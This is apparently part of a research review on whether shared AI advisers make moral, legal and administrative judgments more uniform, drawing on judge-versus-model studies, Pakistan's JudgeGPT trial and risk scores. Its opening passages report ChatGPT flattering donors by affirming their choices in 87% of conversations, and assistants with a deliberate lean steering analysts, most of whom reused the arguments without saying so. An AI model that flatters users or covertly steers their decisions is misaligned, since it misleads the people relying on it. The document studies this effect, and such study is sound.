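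Ordinary assistants may not push everybody the same way either, even when their answers look uniform in tests. In the donation experiment mentioned earlier, from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave away the full amount all 20 times. But when it talked with participants, its suggestions averaged £36.70, with a standard deviation of £18.40. Human advisers' suggestions averaged £35.90 and varied slightly less.

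The model had apparently adapted to what each person already wanted. It affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Testing a model on isolated questions can therefore greatly overstate how uniform its advice will be in practice, at least where users reveal their preferences.

Assistants that favour one option can strongly influence people who rely on them for a task. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used Claude to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. Each of four steps had two defensible methods, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one each analyst's assistant would favour. Analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time. About three-quarters of them reused the assistant's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said so.

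Analysts were randomly assigned assistants with different leanings, so their choices as a group stayed varied. If every assistant had favoured the same method and analysts had followed it equally often, two randomly picked analysts would have chosen differently only 24% of the time, instead of about 50%. These were technical choices, and the researchers had deliberately made the assistants' leanings strong. But a benefits officer who asks a chatbot for help with a hardship case is much more like these analysts than like someone whose chatbot occasionally brings up economic policy.

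In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot that tried to weaken people's political views made them less confident for up to 21 days, while one that tried to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots harden existing views, and it conflicts with the sycophancy experiments, in which flattered users became surer that they were right. The results may differ because the flattered users were judging their own quarrels, where they had more reason to want reassurance.

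### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments compares people who share one chatbot with people who use different ones. A decisive experiment would need both groups, along with people who get advice from other people and people who get none. If opinions narrowed more among people who shared a chatbot than among those who used different ones, monoculture would be responsible. If opinions narrowed equally in both groups, the cause would be taking AI advice at all, or a similarity between the chatbots.

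It would also need far more participants than most of these studies had. If answers follow a bell curve, an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the standard deviation requires about 60 people per group, and a 10% fall requires about 700. In the earlier worked example, one round of advice reduced spread to 0.70 with a shared adviser and 0.76 with different ones. Telling those two results apart would require about 1,100 people per group. Measuring the same people beforehand would reduce these numbers somewhat.

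The experiments should use questions on which people start out divided, because a consistent adviser can create the most agreement there. Researchers would have to record people's verdicts, how strongly they hold them and the reasons they give, since people can grow more alike in one of these without growing more alike in the others. At the end, people should judge new cases without AI, so that researchers don't mistake remembered answers for changed values.

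Participants would also have to use ordinary chatbots for months, asking about their own problems in their own words. A comparison group without AI is harder to find now that so many people use it, but researchers can pay users to stop. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes a 2026 experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Among those in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied. The experiment measured loneliness and social contact, but not moral views.

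A fifth of the participants left before the final survey, and more left from the one-day group. Unequal dropout is especially damaging to a study of how much opinions vary. If the people with the most unusual opinions are the most likely to quit, a group will look more uniform even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

Finally, people influence one another. An officer who never uses a chatbot may still pick up its reasoning from colleagues who do, and an argument in the staff room may undo the chatbot's influence. To measure this, researchers would have to assign whole offices to each condition and compare how much officers disagree within and between offices. They would need dozens of offices, because with 2,000 officers in only four offices, they could hardly separate the chatbot's effect from other differences between the offices.

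## AI and human judges given the same cases

Unlike most moral dilemmas, court cases have already been decided by human judges, and the law makes some rulings more defensible than others. Researchers can therefore give a model the same case file and see whether it rules the same way. Much of this work is about whether models are formalists, meaning that they decide by the legal rule alone, without weighing sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

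### A war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on 31 US federal judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave the judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly modified appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant seem sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

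The judges' decisions depended on which defendant they saw, which is the result to expect if sympathy drives decisions. If precedent drives them, judges should uphold the lower court more often when it followed precedent, whichever defendant they see.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its rulings but sympathy did not, the opposite of the result for human judges. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. Law students in the same experiment as the judges had decided much as GPT-4o did.

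This is only one appeal, and each version had only about eight judges, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. Posner himself has since described it as an influence "at the margins", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

### A car accident with a correct answer

A second pair of experiments makes it harder to say that judges are merciful and models strict. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, only one of which limited the damages. Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which follows the rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses the vaguer standard of which state has the most significant relationship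 to the case. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

In 2026 Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges had reached it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

The judges probably weren't guessing, even though they scored only 52%. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. A judge who always did that would be right about half the time, because each state's law was the correct one in about half the versions. In their 2023 summary of the experiment, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

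The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party either. They may have felt for injured people in general, but the experiment showed no sign of the sympathy for particular individuals that seemed to matter in the war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

### Law or justice, but no balance between them

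*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, is the largest comparison. Its six experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They produced about 50,000 decisions on short written cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice.

People weighed legal rules against justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next.

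A one-sentence instruction was enough to make the models abandon the rules altogether, so their formalism was not a commitment to rules as such. If a court service wrote such an instruction once for all its judges, it would be choosing between strictness and leniency in every case at once, a power that no judge in the study had over other judges' decisions.

Posner explains the formalism by arguing that models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant will usually write an opinion about precedent, so a model trained on such opinions learns about the precedent but not about the judge's sympathy. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models ignored the law so completely when told to be just. They may have treated the instruction as defining what they should consider.

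### Three changes that can look like consistency

Suppose four judges each sentence two people who stole the same amount from an employer. One stole to pay for holidays and the other to pay for a child's medicine. The judges give the first defendant 18, 26, 34 and 42 months, and the second 6, 14, 22 and 30. Every judge takes a year off for the second defendant's circumstances, but the strictest judge gives each of them two years more than the most lenient judge does.

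An AI system that replaced these judges could change three things:

| | Average, holidays | Average, medicine | Strictest judge minus most lenient | Difference between the two defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 30 months | 18 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Less noise only | 30 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Shifted average only | 36 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Lost sensitivity only | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
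| All three | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With less noise, the sentence no longer depends on which judge hears the case. With a shifted average, everyone gets six months more. With lost sensitivity, the reason for the theft no longer affects the sentence. In the last row, the system gives everyone 30 months, which raises the second defendant's average sentence by a year. A study that used only the first defendant would miss this increase. It would find that the average had stayed the same and the arbitrary differences had gone, so the system would look like a pure improvement.

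*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a University of Haifa study by Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), compared sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Perry and colleagues conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

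The first finding is good evidence of less noise. The second is much weaker than it sounds, because a system can come close to the average just by being consistent. In the invented example, the judges' sentences in each case differ from their average by a mean of eight months. A system that gave both defendants 24 months would be off by only six, so it would count as more accurate than the judges in both cases despite ignoring the difference between the cases. A bigger error, such as giving both defendants 30 months, would show up in this measure. Perry and colleagues call the average a conservative benchmark, since nobody knows the correct sentence, but using it also treats judges' disagreements about punishment as errors rather than differences in values.

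Testing sensitivity requires many varied cases. A pilot study on real cases, *Comparing AI and Human judges*, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed, so the models tended to give longer sentences where courts had. The models could still be harsher or more lenient on average, because adding six months to every sentence leaves the correlation unchanged. The pilot also found that different models agreed closely with one another. If that holds generally, courts that bought their systems from different companies would still get similar sentences.

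Newer models seem to respond to circumstances better than the Bar-Ilan results suggest. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's judgment and two bad alternatives, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances and one that relied on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's in 120 cases and to the rigid alternative in seven of the other eight. Claude Sonnet 5's was closest to the court's in 108 cases and to the rigid alternative in 15 of the other 20. When smaller open models erred, their outcomes were usually closer to the alternative that relied on unsupported grounds.

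So the leading models still lean towards formalism when they differ from the court, but they seldom do. One reason may be that judges are supposed to consider circumstances in criminal sentencing, so a formalist can be lenient there, whereas the sympathy in the war crimes appeal was legally irrelevant. GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly often given how much judges differ. It may have recognised some of the cases, which came from public recordings, even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

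Not everyone accepts that models are consistent. At a discussion described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, one speaker argued that models can't stand in for an ordinary reader of legal language because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. Low variation between repeated runs does not rebut this objection if a different prompt or model version would have produced another ruling.

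### Uniformity in one direction

A shift in the average judgement does more harm when a system applies it to everyone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) looked for such a shift in the work of prosecutors, who decide whether to charge a suspect, drop the case or send the person to a treatment or diversion programme. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote more than 140,000 legal memos about 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences, each with a score for how strongly the case favoured prosecution. In the more detailed prompts, a score above 50 meant filing charges.

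The researchers expected racial bias and varied the suspects' names and stated race to test for it, but found no significant difference. The model favoured prosecution almost everywhere. The researchers also made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search or evidence that the suspect had committed no crime. With a detailed prompt from a defence lawyer, a report without a planted flaw scored about 74. A minor flaw lowered the score by 4 points, a moderate one by 6 and a severe one by 35. With a short prompt from a prosecutor, even a severely flawed case scored an estimated 60 or so, still in favour of charging. In one memo, the model predicted that the prosecution would go ahead despite including the fact that a substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

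The defence prompts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the model had to predict what the prosecutor would probably do, and a defence lawyer could honestly give a high answer to that. No human prosecutors judged the same reports in the study, so the model's average can't be compared with theirs. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also an old model and may have missed legal problems that a current one would identify.

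Still, the likely cause remains. Prosecutors write charging documents in confident language, most convictions come from guilty pleas, and dropped cases leave few records. Text about criminal law therefore describes far more prosecutions than decisions not to prosecute.

Pulvino and colleagues point out that American prosecutors answer to local voters. One office may send most drug users to treatment while another charges everyone it can. If both draft their memos with the same model, its tendencies could narrow a difference that voters chose. This would depend partly on automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite other available evidence that should have led one to reject it. The experiment did not test for this bias because it involved no working prosecutors.

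Similar shifts appear when the law asks what is "reasonable". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 models and surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but on several questions they were kinder to the government or to companies. These are the median answers:

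| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

The models' answers were also usually more uniform than people's. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, most models answered 24 hours, as if the law had set a fixed number. But on immigrant detention, the models disagreed with each other more than people did, so answers that shifted towards the government were not always less varied.

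Models can also lean towards the accused. In *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 a mock-jury case that human jurors had already judged. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, a version of the same study, reports that the models convicted in 21% of their verdicts and the people in 49%. The models were more sensitive than the people to how quickly someone had reported the alleged crime, though that doesn't mean this detail deserves more weight.

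### Fairness or a loss of mercy

Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately than human judges made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that this result could mean either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the AI.

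For someone who wants like cases treated alike, the judges did badly in the war crimes experiment. They treated two men with the same legal case differently because one was easier to like. Sympathy of that kind tends to help people who are articulate, familiar or well represented, and a defendant cannot appeal against a judge's dislike. GPT-4o avoided this unfairness, much as critics of noise in judgment would want.

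The experimenters decided in advance which facts were irrelevant, and someone who values mercy could object to that. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who feels that a result is wrong may be responding to something the rule left out. On this view, experience teaches judges when to bend a rule, so ruling like the students doesn't count in GPT-4o's favour. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

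The car accident case slightly weakens both the view that judges depart from the law out of mercy and the view that their departures are noise. Judges departed from the law there without favouring the more sympathetic party, so a departure is not necessarily merciful. But a general wish to compensate injured people is not random either. To distinguish shared moral judgment from noise, researchers would have to ask whether judges depart from a rule in the same cases and can defend doing so afterwards. If they do, a formalist model would remove that shared judgment, but little would be lost if each judge departs in different cases for no stated reason.

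Posner prefers a person to decide even where the law gives no clear answer: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The point is accountability, since a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. The same is true of human judges if their opinions leave out the sympathy that influenced them, but people can question a judge, criticise her or refuse to reappoint her.

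### What a written file leaves out

Nearly all these experiments gave the judge or the model a finished written account. In a trial, somebody has to decide whether a witness is lying before applying any rule. JusticeAxis came closest to testing this by including recordings. When Tu and colleagues replaced the audio with a written description, their system's average score fell by 24 points, more than twice the drop from removing any other component. Tests that use only text may therefore leave out much of what decides a case.

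The study also left out oral argument. In court, a judge inclined to make an exception can ask the lawyers what would happen if every court did the same, and may change her mind. The federal judges had less than an hour and no opposing lawyers to question, so they may have relied more on first impressions than they would in court.

Real rulings can also be appealed. A higher court can correct a judge who ignored a limit on damages, so 52% accuracy in an experiment doesn't mean that about half of such cases would still be wrongly decided after appeal. The higher court can also approve a judge's departure from a rule out of mercy for one person, and turn it into law that applies to everyone.

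The experiments put the model in the judge's place, but a judge who uses AI at work would normally read its answer and then decide. Suppose the four judges in the example each move 30% of the way towards a system that recommends 30 months in every case. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient falls from 24 months to about 17, and the allowance for the parent who stole to buy medicine falls from 12 months to about 8. Each judge may still believe they have taken the parent's circumstances fully into account.

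## Surveys, trials and case reports from working courts

Few American federal judges say they ask AI to recommend outcomes, and those who never ask it for a sentence can't drift towards its recommendation. Many more use it earlier in a case, for research and reviewing documents. A large trial in Pakistan suggests that some judges delegate more to AI than surveys show.

### What American judges say they do

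For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges they had identified below the Supreme Court. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, two used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions.

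With 112 replies, the figures could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, even if the judges who replied were typical. They may not have been, because enthusiasm for AI or embarrassment about using it could have affected who answered. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to represent the courts that set most precedents.

The answers are also inconsistent. Half the judges said they don't use AI in their work, including 15 who had just reported using particular tools. Some may use the tools too rarely to count it. Others may not think of an AI summary inside a familiar research database as "using AI", in which case they are unlikely to be on guard against its influence.

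Judges may also read AI-assisted work without knowing it. Almost 40% said that law clerks or others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some didn't know whether their staff used it. Through a memo, a clerk can pass on a chatbot's framing of a case to a judge who has never used one.

Federal judges' use of AI is fairly concentrated in one tool. About 69 of the respondents had used AI, and 43 of those had used the tool built into Westlaw, a legal research service. If that tool tends to return the same authorities for everyone, it could make research more uniform. But lawyers and judges shared Westlaw's ordinary search long before it had a language model, so some of that uniformity may predate the AI tool.

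The stage at which judges consult AI may matter as much as how often they do. Several judges described it as a starting point for areas of law they didn't know. Experiments on moral advice suggest that undecided people are the easiest to influence, so a model's framing could have the most effect at this stage. One judge, who was very concerned about AI, thought it might help by proposing other conclusions after the chambers had reached its own. A model used this way could supply objections without shaping the judge's first view of the case.

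*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), summarises interviews that the centre and its partners held in late 2025 with 13 judges from ten states, all chosen as early adopters of AI. The judges used it to save time on routine tasks, summarise rulings for the public and make drafts more readable. All 13 agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". They probably meant it, but they could still be influenced without noticing, since most people in the trolley experiments wrongly thought that advice had made no difference to their answers.

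### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The best evidence on what happens when a court system adopts AI comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. The model then answers with footnotes to those passages. For every judge, it has the same hidden instructions to act as a legal assistant and cite only cases it has been given.

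The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 district courts, about half the country's trial judges, to three groups. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures on using JudgeGPT for tasks such as research and drafting, and on checking its answers. The general course covered technology and law without teaching judges how to use the tool.

| Group | Judges | Average increase in logins | Average increase in prompts |
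|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted course | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | (comparison) | (comparison) |

The third group had no access to JudgeGPT, but in a later survey 55% of its members said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who often used other AI systems.

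**Cases resolved.** Court statistics cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. In a district where a fifth of the judges had received both, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen very slightly.

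This estimate rests on one year of results and the first 487 judges to receive the tool. The paper also reports that the share of judges treated has an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. If those values went into the main calculation, a few districts could account for much of the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region. Using the number of trained judges instead of their share also showed an increase, but with much weaker statistical support.

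Participating judges submitted about 4,000 of their judgments, written before and after the training, as part of their courses. A detection tool classed about 15% of the comparison group's text as AI-written. The figure was an estimated 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after the targeted course. There was no clear change in the judgments' length, readability, or signs of gender or religious bias.

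Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge without being told which was which. It rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the comparison group. The difference is only weak statistical evidence of better writing. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a lawyer, though it may still favour AI-assisted prose, as did the evaluators tested by Kim and colleagues.

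The researchers report no measure of whether judgments became more alike in the trial. Their registered plan listed "argument diversity" among the features of judgments they would analyse, but the table they cite for it gives only readability and the number of legal arguments, which they measured by counting references to statutes and precedents. That count is a poor measure of variety, because ten judges who each cite five cases could all cite the same five or cite fifty different ones between them.

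In the main estimate, judges who used JudgeGPT after the targeted course made about three fewer such references per judgment than the comparison group, which averaged about seven. The estimate is too imprecise to establish a fall, but it gives some reason to doubt that easy access to 128,000 opinions led judges to cite more of them.

### What the Pakistani judges asked for

The chat records reveal more than a survey because they contain what judges actually typed. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the prompts. For the average judge, about 40% of conversations included general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. Requests to improve existing text appeared in 17% of conversations, and requests to produce new text in 15%.

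On average, 18% of a judge's conversations were mainly for what the researchers call substantive delegation, in which the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that one brother said had belonged to their late father, and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

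This is much higher than in the American survey, where only two of 110 judges said they used AI to make decisions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Pakistani one is based on conversations rather than judges and includes delegated drafting. Pakistani trial judges also have more reason to delegate. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the average participant decided more than 100 cases a month with little research support. But part of the gap may exist because judges are more willing to ask a chatbot for a decision than to tell a researcher that they did.

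The average judge asked JudgeGPT to find weaknesses in an argument or a draft in only 1.5% of conversations. The targeted course led judges to ask fewer open legal questions and to request more summaries and improvements to their own text. This probably reduced the risk of invented law. The effect on variety is harder to predict, because judges took fewer legal explanations from the model but let it select more of the facts.

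Use of JudgeGPT also declined, from 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of those with accounts. Some judges may have moved to other chatbots, but JudgeGPT alone can't do much to make a country's judgments uniform if most judges stop using it.

### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts have used another kind of shared advice, the risk score, for much longer. A risk score uses details such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Many American judges see one before they decide on bail or a sentence. A state that gives all its judges the same scoring system is in effect testing how shared advice influences their decisions.

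Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed how they set bail but returned to their old habits over time. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges also differed in how often they followed the score's recommendation, and that they overrode it more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges' decisions can therefore differ more than before if some follow a recommendation and others ignore it.

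*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that risk scores had a similarly mixed influence on judges in Virginia. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, as courts traditionally have been, even though the scores rated them as risky partly because of their age. In Virginia, too, judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

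In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They measured performance by accuracy in predicting pretrial misconduct, so the finding doesn't show whether an override was merciful or fair.

These researchers mainly studied release, reoffending and racial disparities, and their main results do not directly measure whether judges came to differ less from one another. Their findings suggest that rapid convergence is unlikely where judges are free to disagree with a score. A language model may be harder to ignore, because it can also write reasons that the judge can copy, whereas a judge given only a numerical score still has to write them.

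### From a shared draft to a precedent

Judgments could become more alike even if no judge delegated a decision to AI. This would start with the case file summary, which determines what a busy judge notices.

Suppose ten judges in different towns hear claims from workers who lost their jobs for missing shifts to nurse a parent. Each file contains a letter showing that the employer let other staff swap shifts. If each judge reads the whole file and has an independent 30% chance of seeing why the letter matters, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. Once she has put the point in a judgment, lawyers elsewhere can use it. If the judges instead all rely on summaries from the same model, and there is a 30% chance that the model consistently picks out such letters, then either all ten judges see the point or none does. Each judge is as likely to see it as before, but the chance that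 it reaches any judgment falls from 97% to 30%.

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a 2026 column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes judges who ask AI to summarise the facts or set out the relevant law, then use some of that text in their judgments. A judge who works this way becomes more an editor of machine-written text than an author. Editing can correct what the draft says, but it is a poor way to discover an argument that the draft left out.

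Precedent could then make the narrowing last. If an appeals court adopts the model's statement of the legal test, lower courts have to apply it, even if their judges never use AI. Later models may also learn the same wording from the published judgment. Appeals courts are therefore the most important place to look for the effect, but the American survey provides the least information about them.

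Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, described a similar process in her June 2026 speech *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026). She worries mainly about an "attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis", rather than a crude mistake. She expects any loss of independence to come through "gradual drift", from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and then standardised outcomes. Courts might come to depend on a few commercial systems that they can't inspect and that suppliers can change without anyone noticing.

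Sharp still supports judges using AI. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had more than 80,000 open cases at the end of 2025, over twice as many as in 2019, and she thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI to help. She lists transcription, translation and the identification of issues among the suitable tasks. The last is in tension with her warning, because deciding what a case is about is one point where a model could narrow a judge's analysis.

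She also does not object to consistency itself. In the same speech she defends England's sentencing guidelines, which courts must follow unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. A public body drafts them, consults widely and publishes the result. They standardise sentences far more openly than a chatbot would, and a judge who departs from them knows what the standard is.

The Slaw column also concedes that some conformity in judgments is good, since precedent and professional convention already constrain judges, and it mentions a Canadian lawyer's doctoral thesis that argues for more standardised reasons. It objects to conformity that nobody chose. The column argues that when judges converge, it should be because they have thought about what serves the parties and the public, not because a model happens to produce certain arguments more often.

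This position is easier to defend than opposing uniformity in general, but it needs evidence that models are narrowing judgments. The column relies on studies of essays and creative writing, including one by Kim and colleagues, and on the study of AI prosecution memos. Sharp offers no examples of convergence. Convergence should also be slower in judging than in essay writing, because lawyers on each side are paid to find arguments the other would rather leave out. That protection weakens if ten employers' lawyers use the same chatbot as the workers' lawyers and the judge.

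AI could also widen what judges consider. A trial judge without a clerk or a good library may know only a few leading cases, and a search tool could find an obscure one that fits better. Researchers could measure whether the gain outweighs the loss.

### How to measure convergence in judgments

Steph Swierenga, a reader of the Slaw column, suggested tracking how similar the wording of judgments is and whether judges cite a shrinking group of authorities. Both measures would need a baseline from before judges began drafting with AI.

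To compare wording, researchers can represent each judgment as a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears. A standard measure of the similarity of two lists, a and b, is

(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for length. Suppose one judge uses "duty" four times and "hardship" once, while another uses "duty" once and "hardship" four times. Counting only those words, their similarity is 8 ÷ 17, or 0.47. If the first judge's next judgment uses "duty" three times and "hardship" twice, and the second judge's uses "duty" twice and "hardship" three times, the similarity rises to 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92. Modern language models can compare meaning in a similar way, as well as vocabulary.

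For citations, a useful measure is the effective number of authorities,

1 ÷ Σp²

where p is each authority's share of all citations. If judges cite 20 cases equally often, the effective number is 20. If one case receives half the citations and the other 19 share the rest equally, it falls to 3.8. A simple count would miss this change, because judges still cite all 20.

Neither measure would show that AI was the cause, because citations also concentrate when a supreme court decides an important case, and judgments also grow more similar when courts adopt a template. Researchers would need to compare similar cases over the same period in courts with and without the tool. They would also need to separate the reasoning from standard passages, since a rise in overall similarity might reflect only tidier prose.

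Judges' decisions need to be tested for uniformity separately from their reasons. Where courts assign cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix, so differences in how often judges grant bail or waive a fee mostly reflect the judges themselves. If those differences shrink after a court adopts AI, decisions have become more uniform. If only the reasons converge, outcomes still depend on which judge hears the case, and the law has fewer arguments to draw on.

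None of the court studies described here includes such an analysis of AI-assisted judgments. The Pakistan trial comes closest to making one possible, because it has randomly assigned groups and judgments from before and after the training. But a test would probably understate any effect, because many judges in the comparison group also used AI. The sample is also small, with judgments from only about 260 judges in the main analysis of quality, and the judges chose which judgments to submit. Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so a larger study would first have to collect them.

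## Evidence from public administration and ethics committees

Public offices decide far more cases than courts do, and most of those cases never reach a judge. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so they write many rules in broad terms and leave officials to judge how those terms apply to a particular person. This freedom is called official discretion. A benefits officer, for example, decides whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. A child protection worker decides whether a filthy kitchen amounts to neglect, and an immigration officer decides whether deporting a father would be too harsh on his children.

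*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) reports that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided whether to investigate calls about roughly 1,900 children a month in 2017 and early 2018. Small differences in judgment add up over that many cases, so a worker who is slightly stricter than her colleagues can affect hundreds of families without stating a moral position.

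### From many officers to a few designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers were moving this discretion to system analysts and software designers. In some large agencies, they had become the key actors, and the "street-level" officials who used to deal with clients one by one had disappeared.

If a law requires an agency to waive an overpayment in cases of "serious hardship", five hundred officers would draw the line in different places. A designer who automates the decision has to turn the phrase into a rule a computer can apply, such as savings below $1,000 and at least one dependent child. The designer exercises discretion once, and the rule governs every later case. Even if officers still make the final decision, the form on their screens limits what they can consider, so a dying parent may not count if the form has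 no box for it.

A cutoff removes differences between officers, and with them the chance that one officer will notice what the rule has missed. But the cutoff is written down, so a lawyer can challenge it, and two families in the same position get the same answer.

A language model could move discretion further without that advantage. It can assess from a family's letter whether the hardship is serious, even if nobody has defined "serious". Its threshold comes from its training, and the people at the company that trained it may never have thought about benefit overpayments. This assumes that officials follow the system's recommendations.

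### Whether people follow the algorithm

Two experiments tested for automation bias by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who thought the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who thought it came from a human expert.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of who or what made it. Because of this pattern, called selective adherence, shared advice need not lead to uniform treatment. If officials accept a low score for one group and question it for another, the same algorithm can widen differences in how they treat people with the same record. Kentucky judges similarly overrode risk scores more often for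 some Black defendants.

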